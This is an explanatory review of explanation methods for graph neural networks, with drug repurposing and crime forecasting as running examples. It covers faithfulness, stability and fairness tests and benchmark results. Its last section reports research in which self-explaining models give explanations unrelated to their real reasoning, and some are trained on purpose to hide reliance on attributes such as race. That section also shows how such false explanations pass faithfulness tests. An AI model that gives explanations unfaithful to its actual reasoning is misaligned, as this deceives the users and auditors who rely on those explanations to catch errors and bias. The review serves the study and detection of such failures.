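# Trust in and reliance on explanations of graph models in drug repurposing and crime forecasting

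## Graph models, explanations and reliance

A graph model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a network of connected things. In drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, the network links drugs to the proteins they act on and to the diseases those proteins are involved in, and the model estimates which drugs might treat which diseases. In crime forecasting, the network usually links the districts of a city, and the model estimates what crime the police will record in each district over the coming days. Clinicians, laboratory scientists, police officers and residents then have to decide how much to trust these estimates. Because each prediction depends on thousands of learned numbers, researchers have built explanation methods, which are algorithms that present part of the network as the reason for a prediction.

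Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, give the usual argument for explanation methods, which has two parts. The first is that graph neural networks (GNNs), a popular kind of graph model, are increasingly used in critical applications. The second is that stakeholders must clearly understand how a model behaves before they can judge when and how much to rely on it, or notice its biases and errors. Stakeholders here are people who build, use or oversee a system, or are affected by it.

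### The evidence for critical use

In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal and colleagues give drug repurposing and crime forecasting as examples of critical use, with one citation for each. For drug repurposing, they cite *Modeling Polypharmacy Side Effects with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zitnik, Agrawal and Leskovec, 2018), which shares an author with their paper. The cited work is about side effects, not repurposing. Its model, Decagon, predicts which pairs of drugs together cause a side effect that neither drug causes alone. The network contains 645 drugs and 19,085 proteins but no diseases, and an edge between two drugs represents one of 964 side effects.

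Zitnik and colleagues tested Decagon on existing data rather than in a clinic. For each side effect, they held back a tenth of the known drug pairs for testing. Decagon scored a true pair above a false one about 87 percent of the time on average, against 79 percent for the best alternative. They then searched the medical literature for the ten highest-ranked predictions that were not already in the data and found support for five. Their stated aim was to flag drug combinations for follow-up in pharmacological studies, a more modest goal than advising prescribers.

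The crime citation is to a 2020 conference paper by Guangyin Jin and colleagues, "Addressing crime situation forecasting task with temporal graph convolutional neural network approach". The title refers to a forecasting method, not to police deployment. The 2023 survey *Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks for Predictive Learning in Urban Computing* lists the paper with other crime-prediction models.

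*A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) calls GNNs unsuitable for decision support in critical domains because they are black boxes. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) says that opacity limits trust in fields such as healthcare. On this account, the models need explanations before people can use them, whereas *Probing GNN Explainers* describes the models as already in use. The two citations fit the more cautious account better.

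The claim about people does not depend on the citations, but it is too strong as worded. Suppose a pharmacologist knows that five of a model's last ten suggestions held up in the laboratory. She can decide how many of the next ten are worth testing without knowing how the model works, but she cannot use the track record to tell which ones will hold up. To improve on a track record, explanations have to help her judge individual predictions.

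### How a graph model arrives at a prediction

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a knowledge graph both have types: a node may be a drug or a protein, an edge may mean "targets" or "treats". Take an invented knowledge graph with two drugs, three proteins, one disease and six edges:

- drug A targets protein P
- drug A targets protein R
- protein P interacts with protein Q
- drug B targets protein Q
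- protein Q has a known association with disease D
- drug B treats disease D

Link prediction is the task of estimating whether a missing edge in a graph should exist, such as an edge between drug A and disease D.

A GNN computes node representations by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) breaks a round of message passing into three steps. First, the model computes a message between each pair of connected nodes from their current representations and the relation between them. Each node then aggregates the messages from its neighbourhood. Finally, it combines the aggregate with its own previous representation to form a new one.

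Each node in the invented graph holds a single number. Protein Q starts at 1, for example because laboratory data show that it is overactive in inflamed tissue, and every other node starts at 0. In each round, every node adds half the sum of its neighbours' numbers to its own.

| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drug B | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
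| Protein P | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Protein Q | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Protein R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease D | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Drug A lies two steps from Q, so nothing from Q reaches it in the first round. In the second round it receives half of P's 0.5, or 0.25. The score for a possible "treats" edge is the drug's final number multiplied by the disease's. Drug A scores 0.25 × 1.25, or about 0.31, while Drug B, the known treatment, scores 1.56.

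Real models differ in scale and in where the weights come from. Zitnik and colleagues define one round of Decagon by a formula that, in lighter notation, reads

$$x_i' = \phi\Big(a_i x_i + \sum_{r} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} a_{ijr} W_r x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers that node $i$ holds before the round, and $x_i'$ is the list it holds afterwards. $N_r(i)$ is the set of its neighbours along edges of type $r$, and $W_r$ is the table of weights for that edge type in that round. The constants $a$ adjust for the number of neighbours, and $\phi$ replaces negative results with zero. The invented graph uses a weight of one half for every edge type and 1 for the node itself. Decagon learns its weights by adjusting them until known edges score higher than randomly drawn pairs. Each of its nodes holds 64 numbers after the first round and 32 after the second. Each of those numbers combines contributions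 from many neighbours, so a pharmacologist can learn little from reading the weights.

Crime models apply the same kind of arithmetic to a map. In *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks* (2025), each node is a 3 km by 3 km square of the city, the edges record where the squares are relative to one another, and the starting numbers are past counts of each type of crime. The model predicts the count of each crime type in each square at the next time step. *Spatial-Temporal Meta-path Guided Explainable Crime Prediction* (Sun, Chen and Yin, 2022) adds nodes for factors such as income level, job type and urban facilities. Two districts far apart on the map can then be two steps apart in the graph because both have high incomes.

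### One prediction, explained by nodes, by a subgraph and by a path

One way to find out why drug A scores 0.31 for disease D is to remove the edges one at a time and run the two rounds again after each removal.

| Edge removed | Score of drug A for disease D |
|---|---|
| none | 0.31 |
| A–P | 0 |
| P–Q | 0 |
| Q–D | 0.06 |
| B–Q | 0.25 |
| B–D | 0.25 |
| A–R | 0.31 |

An explanation by nodes would list proteins P and Q, since the score falls to zero without either, and perhaps drug B, ranked lower. An explanation by subgraph would show the five edges other than A–R, which together reproduce the full score. An explanation by path would give the chain from drug A through P and Q to disease D. This reads almost like a sentence from a pharmacology paper: the drug acts on P, P interacts with Q, and Q is involved in the disease.

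The path also suggests a laboratory experiment to check whether binding P changes the activity of Q. But the path alone yields a score of only 0.25. The remaining fifth of the score comes through drug B, which the path does not show.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model used, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. The subgraph is the more faithful explanation here, but many readers would find the path more plausible. A plausible explanation can even be entirely unfaithful. If protein R were well known for its role in inflammation, for example, "Drug A targets R" would persuade many clinicians, although R contributes nothing to the score.

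A faithful explanation can be useful even when it looks implausible. Suppose a model forecasts robberies in a quiet district, and a faithful explanation traces the forecast to last year's street festival, which the city has since cancelled. The festival looks absurd as a reason to expect robberies this year, so the explanation gives the analyst grounds to discard the forecast, whereas a method tuned to please its readers would have hidden the problem.

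An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be wrong about the world. If the edge between P and Q entered the graph through a database error, a perfectly faithful explanation would still show it. A reader needs independent knowledge of the proteins to catch the mistake. Formal measures of faithfulness, and of stability under small changes to the input, would not reveal the error either.

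### Families of explanation method

Agarwal and colleagues sort the methods that explain an already trained GNN into gradient, perturbation and surrogate methods.

Gradient methods measure how much the output moves when an input number changes very slightly. In the invented graph, raising protein R's starting number from 0 to 0.01 lifts the score by about 0.013, twice as much as the same change to protein Q. A plain gradient therefore ranks R above Q, even though deleting R leaves the score unchanged. The gradient measures sensitivity to a change that has not happened, while deletion measures what the present score depends on. Integrated Gradients refines the method by averaging the gradients along the path from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplying by the difference between the two inputs. With a baseline of all zeros, it assigns the whole 0.31 to Q and nothing to R. Ying and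 colleagues add that gradients work poorly on discrete inputs such as edges, which are either present or absent.

Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the input and observe how the output changes, as in the table of removed edges. Trying every combination takes too long on a large graph, so Ying and colleagues' GNNExplainer learns a mask over edges and node features. It searches for a small subgraph that preserves as much information as possible about the model's prediction.

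Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour around one node and use that model as the explanation. GraphLIME, for instance, selects the few node features that best account for the GNN's predictions in a node's neighbourhood. How far a reader can rely on the explanation therefore depends on how closely the simpler model matches the GNN.

Built-in methods make the explanation part of the model. Sun and colleagues connect districts through paths of the form district-factor-district, and their model learns an attention weight for each kind of path. The weights show how much income or urban facilities contributed to a forecast. Sun and colleagues also hope to shed light on the causes of crime, but the weights cannot do this by themselves, because a forecast can draw heavily on income even if income is only correlated with crime. Built-in methods can also explain individual predictions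 poorly. In the attention-based GNNs that Ying and colleagues reviewed, an edge had the same learned value for every prediction, although it may matter for one node and not for another.

Any of these explanations can show why a prediction came out as it did. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have produced a different prediction, such as removing the edge between A and P in the invented graph. Prado-Romero and colleagues give the example of an imagined decision-support system for drug repurposing. The system rejects the antibiotic cephalexin for an infection and shows that changing the molecule into amoxicillin would reverse the decision. Because this explanation proposes a different drug, it could help a chemist with drug design but would offer little to a clinician choosing among existing medicines.

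### Trust, reliance and ten predictions

Ying and colleagues put increased trust first among the benefits of explaining a GNN. Agarwal and colleagues want stakeholders to judge when and how much to rely on one. An explanation method can increase trust in a model while making it harder to judge how far to rely on it.

Trust is the belief that a system will serve one's purpose, while reliance is acting on its output. A patrol officer ordered to drive through the district highlighted by a forecast relies on the forecast whether or not he trusts it. A physician may trust a drug repurposing model but never act on its suggestions because her hospital does not stock the drugs. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Neither a questionnaire about trust nor a count of how often people follow the model measures appropriate reliance.

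A count of correct decisions can also hide differences in how people rely on a model. Suppose a model makes ten predictions and eight are right. Ruth accepts all ten, while Karim rejects the two wrong predictions and two of the right ones, so each of them makes eight correct decisions.

| Predictions | The model is | Ruth | Karim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | right | accepts, correctly | accepts, correctly |
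| 7–8 | right | accepts, correctly | rejects, a missed opportunity |
| 9–10 | wrong | accepts, an error | rejects, correctly |
| Correct decisions | | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Ruth's score is the model's accuracy, so if the next batch contains five wrong predictions, she will make five errors. Karim separates good predictions from bad ones, but he also rejects some good ones. Let $p$ be the share of predictions that are right, and suppose that he continues to catch every error and reject a quarter of the right predictions. Ruth then decides correctly in a share $p$ of cases and Karim in a share $1 - 0.25p$. Their shares are equal at $p = 0.8$, which is why the table shows a tie. If the model is right half the time, Karim decides correctly in about 88 percent of cases and Ruth in 50 percent. If it is right 95 percent of the time, Ruth does better, with 95 percent against Karim's 76.

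Ruth and Karim also make different kinds of mistakes, and how much each kind matters depends on the decision. In an early laboratory screen, a wasted experiment may have a weight of 1 and a missed treatment a weight of 5. Ruth's two wasted experiments then total 2, and Karim's two missed treatments total 10. For a prescriber who already has a good standard drug, the weights may well be reversed, because giving a patient a useless drug does more harm than passing over a second useful one. Ruth's errors then total 10 and Karim's 2. Accepting every prediction is therefore sensible in the laboratory but not for the prescriber, even though the model and its ten predictions are the same.

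Ten cases are too few to establish that Karim has any skill, because someone who rejected four of the ten at random would catch both errors 13 percent of the time. A study of reliance therefore needs many wrong predictions, and a sample made up mostly of correct ones will not include enough.

Finally, suppose a researcher shows Karim explanations that look equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, and he starts to accept every prediction. His score stays at 8 of 10, so a study that records only correct decisions would find no effect. If it also measures trust, it may report an improvement, even though he has lost the ability to catch errors. Explanations that supported appropriate reliance would lead him to accept predictions 7 and 8 and still reject 9 and 10. To do this, they must look different when the model is wrong, in a way he can recognise with the knowledge he has.

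### Who has to decide, and what

That knowledge varies with the person, and so does the decision.

| Field | Stakeholder | Decision | What an explanation would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Laboratory scientist | Which drug to test | A mechanism that an experiment can check |
| Drugs | Clinician | Whether to prescribe | Reasons that bear on this patient, alongside evidence of benefit and harm |
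| Drugs | Patient | Whether to take the drug | An account of why this drug and how uncertain the benefit is |
| Crime | Police analyst or commander | Where to patrol | The records behind the forecast, and whether they still apply |
| Crime | Officer or social worker | Whom to visit | The facts about the person that produced the score |
| Crime | Resident | Whether to contest a patrol pattern or a visit | Which data counted, and which of them are wrong |
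| Both | Model developer | Whether to correct the model | Patterns of error or bias across many predictions |

The laboratory scientist takes the least risk in accepting a prediction, because accepting it means testing it, and the test will expose most errors before a patient takes the drug. A path such as the one from drug A to disease D can give her a starting point even if it is incomplete. A clinician deciding whether the same prediction justifies a prescription has no such test to catch errors first, and a plausible mechanism does not show that a drug works in people.

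Patrols give weaker feedback on a crime forecast than laboratory tests give on a drug prediction. If officers patrol a district all night and record no robbery, the forecast may have been wrong, or their presence may have kept robbers away. Analysts can follow a poor forecast for months without a clear sign of error, so they have a greater need than laboratory scientists for explanations that show when a prediction rests on bad reasons.

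The decision to visit someone is about a named person, whereas the district graphs described above score places, so the evidence on this decision has to come partly from other kinds of models. The person visited doesn't get to accept or reject the score, because someone else has already acted on it. He can only contest it, and a faithful map of influential districts may be less useful to him for this than a single line showing that the model counted an arrest that never took place.

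## Tests of explanation methods for graph neural networks

Explanations of a GNN trained on millions of edges are hard to check. Removing edges one at a time and recalculating the score is easy in a graph with six edges but impractical at that scale, and developers rarely have a list of correct explanations to compare with. Agarwal and colleagues therefore chose three properties that they could measure from the model's behaviour alone: faithfulness, stability and fairness preservation. They defined each formally and audited seven explanation methods against them.

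### Definitions of the three properties

Let $f$ be a GNN that sorts nodes into classes. Its output for node $u$ is a list of probabilities, one for each class. $G_u$ is the part of the graph that the model uses for $u$. The explanation $E_u$ is a mask, with a 1 for every feature or edge that it keeps and a 0 for every one that it leaves out. Applying the mask to the graph gives $t(E_u, G_u)$, so $f(t(E_u, G_u))$ is the model's prediction from the explanation alone. The tester also makes copies of $u$ with small changes to its features and a few rewired edges, and puts $u$ and its copies in a set $K$. The explanation is faithful if

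$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u' \in K} \big\| f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\|_2 \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a very small number. The left-hand side is the average distance between the model's predictions from the full graph and its predictions from the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues call it unfaithfulness, so lower values are better.

Suppose a model gives a drug a probability of 0.9 for "treats the disease" and 0.1 for "does not treat it". From the masked graph, it gives 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is

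$$\sqrt{(0.9-0.7)^2 + (0.1-0.3)^2} \approx 0.28$$

on a scale that runs from 0 to about 1.41 when there are two classes. The explanation has lost some of the model's confidence, but the drug still comes out as a likely treatment. Now suppose that the full graph gives (0.6, 0.4) and the masked graph (0.4, 0.6). The distance is again 0.28, yet this time the drug has gone from a likely treatment to an unlikely one. A user who acts on the model's verdict would care a great deal about the difference, and the score does not register it.

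Stability concerns the explanation itself. If $u'$ is a slightly altered copy of $u$ for which the model's prediction stays the same, the two explanations should be nearly the same too:

$$D(E_u, E_{u'}) \le \delta$$

Here $D$ is a distance between two masks. An analyst who corrects one minor record and reruns a crime forecast would be right to worry if the forecast stayed the same but its explanation changed completely.

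Fairness preservation comes in two versions. For the counterfactual version, the tester flips a sensitive feature of the node, such as gender, and leaves everything else alone. Calling the flipped node $u^s$, the definition requires

$$D(E_u, E_{u^s}) \propto f(G_u) - f(G_{u^s})$$

Flipping the feature should change the explanation if and only if it changes the prediction. In their experiments, however, Agarwal and colleagues measured only how much the explanation changed and counted smaller changes as better. A method that gave the same explanation for men and women would therefore get a perfect score even if the model discriminated between them.

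The group version uses statistical parity, the gap between two groups in how often they receive the favourable prediction:

$$SP = \big| \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) \big|$$

The tester calculates this gap from the model's ordinary predictions and again from its predictions given only the explanation. The explanation preserves group fairness if the two gaps differ by at most $\delta$.

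Suppose the model gives the favourable prediction to 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. From the explanation alone, it gives the favourable prediction to 50 percent of each. The mismatch is $|0.20 - 0| = 0.20$, and anyone using the explanation to check whether the model treats the groups alike would miss the bias. Because $SP$ is an absolute value, the measure does not detect when an explanation reverses the direction of the bias. If the predictions from the explanation favoured the second group by 20 points, both gaps would equal 0.20 and the mismatch would be zero.

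### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues also proved upper bounds on how badly an explanation can violate each property. Theorem 1 covers faithfulness:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} \le \gamma \, \frac{1+|K|}{|K|} \, \|\Delta\|_2$$

The term $\Delta$ is what the model loses when the explanation leaves out part of the input. For GraphLIME, which explains by node features, it consists of the features that the explanation drops. For GraphMASK, which explains by edges, it is the change in the information from neighbours when the dropped edges are removed. The factor $\gamma$ depends on the model and is a product of Lipschitz constants, each of which limits how much one step of the calculation can enlarge a difference in its input.

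The proof starts from the change that masking makes to the first layer's input. The layer's weights, the activation function, the final layer and the step that turns the results into probabilities can each amplify this change only up to a maximum factor. Multiplying the size of the change by these maximum factors gives an upper limit on the effect on the prediction. The limit is therefore low when the explanation leaves out little that matters, or when the model's weights are small, so that any change in input has little effect.

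An upper bound on unfaithfulness is informative when it is low but rules out very little when it is high. If $\gamma = 2$, $K$ contains ten nodes and $\|\Delta\|_2 = 0.5$, the bound is $2 \times 1.1 \times 0.5 = 1.1$, and the true unfaithfulness could be anywhere from 0 to 1.1. If $\gamma = 4$, the bound rises to 2.2, which exceeds the largest possible distance between two-class predictions, so it excludes nothing. An explanation with a smaller upper bound is also not necessarily more faithful than another. The easiest way to get a bound of zero is to keep the entire graph, which makes $\Delta$ zero but doesn't explain the prediction.

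Agarwal and colleagues compared the bounds with measured unfaithfulness on a graph of German credit applicants. No method's unfaithfulness exceeded its bound, as the theorem implies. Ranking the methods by their bounds gave roughly the same order as ranking them by measurement, with a rank correlation of 0.72, so the bounds were a fair guide to which methods would be more faithful on that dataset. However, a developer who can calculate the bound can usually measure the unfaithfulness as well.

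The bounds for stability have a similar form. For plain gradients, the upper bound on instability rises with the size of the alteration and with the model's weights, so explanations of an erratic model can also be erratic.

### Seven methods against random choice

The experiments used nine datasets. Five are graphs of academic papers, and one, MUTAG, is a collection of molecules. The other three, German credit, Credit defaulter and Recidivism, describe people and include sensitive features such as race or gender, so the fairness results come from these three. None of the nine is a drug repurposing graph or a map of city districts. Every method had to select the top 25 percent of features or edges.

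As controls, Agarwal and colleagues added one method that picks randomly among the node's features and another that picks randomly among its edges. A method that has found what the model relies on should beat both easily. The table below gives their results for two of the datasets, a graph of people who may default on credit and a citation network called Ogbn-arxiv. Lower is better in every column.

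| Method | Family | Credit: unfaithfulness | Credit: instability | Ogbn-arxiv: unfaithfulness | Ogbn-arxiv: instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Node Features | random | 0.098 | 0.426 | 0.529 | 0.375 |
| Random Edges | random | 0.020 | 0.376 | 0.431 | 0.378 |
| VanillaGrad | gradient | 0.092 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.359 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.528 | 0.372 |
| GraphLIME | surrogate | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.374 |
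| PGMExplainer | surrogate | 0.283 | 0.156 | 0.413 | 0.270 |
| GraphMASK | perturbation | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.586 | 0.125 |
| GNNExplainer | perturbation | 0.021 | 0.375 | 0.430 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | perturbation | 0.028 | 0.364 | 0.338 | 0.381 |

On the credit graph, only GraphMASK was more faithful than a random selection of edges. GNNExplainer, the best known of the methods, did no better than random selection on either dataset. Agarwal and colleagues report that Random Edges had lower unfaithfulness than every other method on most of the datasets. Random baselines also did at least as well as the established methods when the task was to predict links or classify whole graphs.

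They do not explain why random edges did so well. One possible reason is that an edge mask leaves the node's own features untouched, and the model may need little else. If a node's neighbours also resemble one another, any quarter of them will send it much the same message. The credit results fit this explanation, since all the edge-selecting methods scored between 0.012 and 0.028 there. Whatever the reason, a low unfaithfulness score is poor evidence that a method has found the important edges when random edges get the same score.

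The instability scores can be compared with what chance would produce. If $D$ is the share of positions at which two masks disagree, two independent random picks of a quarter of the edges will disagree at $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ of the positions on average. Random Edges and GNNExplainer both scored almost exactly that. GNNExplainer's explanations before and after a tiny change to a node therefore seem to have overlapped about as much as two random picks would. On Ogbn-arxiv, only PGMExplainer and GraphMASK were clearly more stable than chance.

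Tests of stability should also measure faithfulness, because a method that always returned the same edges would be perfectly stable whatever the model did. GraphMASK was the most stable method on both the credit graph and Ogbn-arxiv. On the credit graph it was also the most faithful and scored best on both kinds of fairness, but on Ogbn-arxiv it was the least faithful.

On average across all the node classification datasets, perturbation methods did best on faithfulness and group fairness, while surrogate methods did best on stability and counterfactual fairness. No method did well on every measure. Results also varied widely within families. On the credit graph, for example, PGMExplainer's unfaithfulness score was more than seven times GraphLIME's, although both are surrogate methods.

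The four scores also overlap, so they amount to closer to two separate tests than four. Unfaithfulness and group fairness mismatch had a correlation of 0.87, and instability and counterfactual mismatch had a correlation of 0.85. Both correlations are unsurprising, because an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions will also reproduce most of the gap between groups, and flipping a sensitive feature is another way of altering a node.

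All seven methods date from 2021 or earlier, so this ranking is too old to guide the choice of a method today. Comparing methods with random choice is still useful, and later studies have continued to do it.

### Graphs with planted explanations

Several of the same researchers then tried to provide test graphs with known correct explanations. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduced GraphXAI, a software library for testing explanation methods, and ShapeGGen, which generates artificial graphs for it. ShapeGGen plants copies of a small shape, such as a triangle, in a larger graph and makes the labels depend on them. It gives the nodes some features that correlate with the label and others that are random noise. It can also add a protected attribute and control how strongly that attribute influences the labels. Because the researchers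 know how the labels arose, they know which nodes, edges and features a correct explanation should contain.

Some tests plant a known explanation in the data and score a method's accuracy by how much its explanation overlaps with the planted one. If the planted explanation is a triangle with three edges and the method returns four edges, two of them from the triangle, there are two hits, two false alarms and one miss, so the score is $2/(2+2+1) = 0.4$. Where several explanations would be equally correct, as in molecules with more than one harmful chemical group, the score uses the one closest to the method's explanation.

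GraphXAI also measures unfaithfulness, but as $1 - e^{-KL}$, where $KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is about 0.11 for the drug whose probabilities went from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), and about 0.08 for the drug whose probabilities went from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6). By this measure, the second explanation is more faithful even though it reverses the prediction, whereas the 2022 audit's formula would score the two equally.

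Agarwal, Queen and colleagues tested eight methods, most of them from the earlier audit. SubgraphX, a perturbation method that was not in the audit, gave the most accurate and most faithful explanations on average. Again, no method did well on every property. Random choice was still hard to beat for node features, where the most faithful method improved on it by only 0.001.

Explanations were much less faithful when the correct explanation was larger. Average unfaithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 when the planted shape was a house (a square with a triangle on top) and about 60 percent lower when it was a triangle. If the same holds outside artificial graphs, it is a problem for drug repurposing, where a mechanism can run through many proteins and pathways. An explanation method that works well on short mechanisms researchers already understand could fail on the longer ones they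 need it to explain.

To test fairness, the researchers trained models on two kinds of graph. In the first, the protected attribute had no influence on the labels, so flipping it should not have changed the explanation, but with most methods it did. In the second, the attribute strongly influenced the labels, so flipping it should have changed the explanation, but most methods returned nearly the same one. A reader could therefore have suspected bias where there was none and missed it where it was strong. This test is better than the audit's measure of counterfactual fairness because a method that never changes its explanation can no longer pass.

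In any test with planted explanations, the model may reach the right label without using the planted explanation. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues raise this objection to earlier benchmarks. Suppose that nodes near a triangle usually have more edges than other nodes. A GNN could then predict the label by counting edges, without detecting triangles. A method that correctly reported the edge counts would score worse than one that highlighted the triangle, even though the GNN did not use the triangle itself. The problem is worse if the model predicts poorly, because there is then even less reason to think that it uses the planted shape.

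ShapeGGen's design aims to rule out such alternative routes, and the researchers can check that the model predicts well, but neither precaution proves that a particular trained model reaches its predictions in the intended way. Comparisons with human judgement have the same problem. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for GNN explanations, scores plausibility by how well an explanation agrees with reasons that people have marked. When the explanation and the marked reasons disagree, the explanation method may be wrong, or the model may have learned a correlation no person would use, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between these cases.

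### Judging explanations by how well models generalise

In February 2026, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal proposed a new test of explanations in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They note that an explanation can closely match a model's behaviour and still miss the true causes of the outcome. In drug discovery, they argue, a chemist wants the part of the molecule that produces the effect. That part should still predict the effect in unfamiliar molecules, while accidental correlations should no longer hold. They therefore use the explanations to train a new model and test it on data unlike its training data ("out-of-distribution" data).

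Their procedure has several steps. They sort a set of molecules by a property such as weight, divide it into quarters and train an ordinary GNN on one of them. An explanation method then explains the model's predictions, and the researchers extract the connected pattern that its explanations most often highlight. Next they train a second GNN with a penalty for reacting to any node outside that pattern. Finally, they test both models on the other quarters. If $P_0$ is the accuracy of the ordinary model and $P_E$ that of the model guided by method $E$, the Explanation-Generalization Score is

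$$EGS(E) = \frac{P_E - P_0}{P_0} \times 100\%$$

An improvement in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.735, for example, gives a score of 5 percent.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two artificial datasets and two sets of real molecules, using eight explanation methods and four kinds of GNN. They first used correct explanations as guidance, which came from the generator for the artificial graphs and from expert annotations for the molecules. In their main comparison, the correct explanations raised accuracy on every dataset and split, by 0.01 to 10.58 percent. The explanation methods did worse. On MUTAG, most of them helped, but much less than the expert annotations, and one gradient method lowered accuracy on two splits.

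Some of the scores reflect the procedure more than the explanations. Many methods scored zero on the dataset with planted triangles. The extracted pattern had often shrunk to a chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs, so the penalty had no nodes left to act on and the second model was the same as the first. Even correct explanations gave negative scores in two cases with one kind of GNN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the annotations were incomplete or that the guidance did not suit that architecture. They also report the best result among the unfamiliar quarters for each split, which is generous.

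A larger problem is that a faithful explanation of a bad model should score poorly, because it reveals reasons that do not hold up elsewhere. An analyst deciding whether to discard a crime forecast needs to see those reasons. Conversely, a method that ignored the model and highlighted the known cause would score very well without showing what the model had done. The score therefore suits a chemist who wants to learn about molecules, but not an auditor who wants to learn about a model. It also rates an explanation method as a whole by one common pattern, so a high score does not show that the explanation of a single prediction can be trusted.

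### Self-explaining models that hide their reasons

In a self-explaining GNN, an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. The subgraph is the explanation, and it would appear to be faithful by construction.

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) tested several self-explainable models, using random subgraphs for comparison, and found their faithfulness "far from perfect". Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, wrote that the classifiers in those results seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to the models' own explanations. They describe several ways that information from outside the explanation can reach the classifier. For instance, the extractor may give irrelevant edges a low weight instead of zero, or pass on node representations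 that already contain information from the rest of the graph.

*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, January 2026) revealed the most serious failure. It proved that several popular self-explaining models can predict perfectly while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach the prediction. In the paper's example, graphs have red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which carry no information because they are always there.

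A model can still solve the task if its extractor counts the red and blue nodes. The extractor selects the green node as the explanation if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier has learned to predict "red" from a green node and "blue" from a violet one. It uses only the explanation, as its designers intended, but the explanation encodes a decision that the extractor has already made. A user would see the green node as the reason for the prediction and learn nothing about the counting. In a model that scores people, the same method could hide the use of race.

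Azzolin, Teso and colleagues then deliberately trained models to give meaningless explanations chosen in advance, such as background pixels for images of digits and punctuation for sentences. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, the models' explanations matched the chosen ones with a score of at least 92 out of 100. Accuracy hardly fell in most cases. On MUTAG, for instance, the accuracy of a model called GSAT went from 80.6 to 79.6 percent. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models to give explanations that closely matched human expectations while also relying on attributes that the explanations left out, which shows that a plausible explanation does not rule out this kind of deception.

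These models made it possible to test the tests. Since the researchers knew the explanations to be unfaithful, a good faithfulness test should have rejected nearly all of them. The percentages that each test rejected for GSAT were:

| Test | What the tester changes | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Deletes everything outside the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
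| Fid+ | Deletes the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| RFid− | Deletes random edges outside the explanation | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Suf | Swaps everything outside for part of another graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| CF | Alters both parts according to the model's relevance scores | 50 | 95 | 68 | 37 |
| EST | Deletes many different combinations outside the explanation | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

Suf, the test that swaps in part of another graph, detected almost every false explanation on MUTAG but almost none on the coloured nodes, so its results on one kind of data would have poorly predicted its results on another.

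The example with coloured nodes shows how a false explanation can pass a test. The extractor selects the green node when a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, so the model gives the green node as its explanation for a graph with five red nodes and three blue ones. If the tester deletes everything else, the red and blue counts are both zero. The extractor therefore selects green again, the prediction stays the same, and the explanation passes. Deleting edges does not help either, because the model only counts nodes. But if the tester deletes only the five red nodes, the extractor switches to violet and the prediction flips.

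EST, short for Extension Sufficiency Test, is the researchers' own proposal and looks for deletions of this sort. For an explanation $R$ of a graph $G$, it calculates

$$EST(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

where $f$ is the complete self-explaining model and $d$ a distance between predictions. In words, the tester keeps the explanation, tries different selections of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. Trying them all would take too long, so the researchers allowed 50 attempts for each graph. With more attempts, the rejection rate in the hardest cases rose from about half to about 65 percent.

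EST was the most dependable of the tests, but it still missed many explanations that had been deliberately made false. It can also reject a faithful explanation, because a graph with half its nodes missing may be so unlike the training data that this alone changes the model's prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept these mistaken rejections so that fewer users are deceived. EST also cannot detect padding, where an explanation contains the relevant nodes along with many irrelevant ones.

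Deliberate deception requires control over the training, which a company selling predictions as a service would have. Models can also produce meaningless explanations by accident, as some did when the researchers trained them in the usual way with settings that favoured short explanations. One model, SMGNN, classified digits with 87 percent accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected over 99 percent of its explanations. GSAT, trained on the same digits, highlighted the digit, and EST rejected about 2 percent. On the sentences, SMGNN did well and picked out emotionally charged words. A developer thus has to test each trained model, because neither its design nor good results on other data guarantee meaningful explanations.

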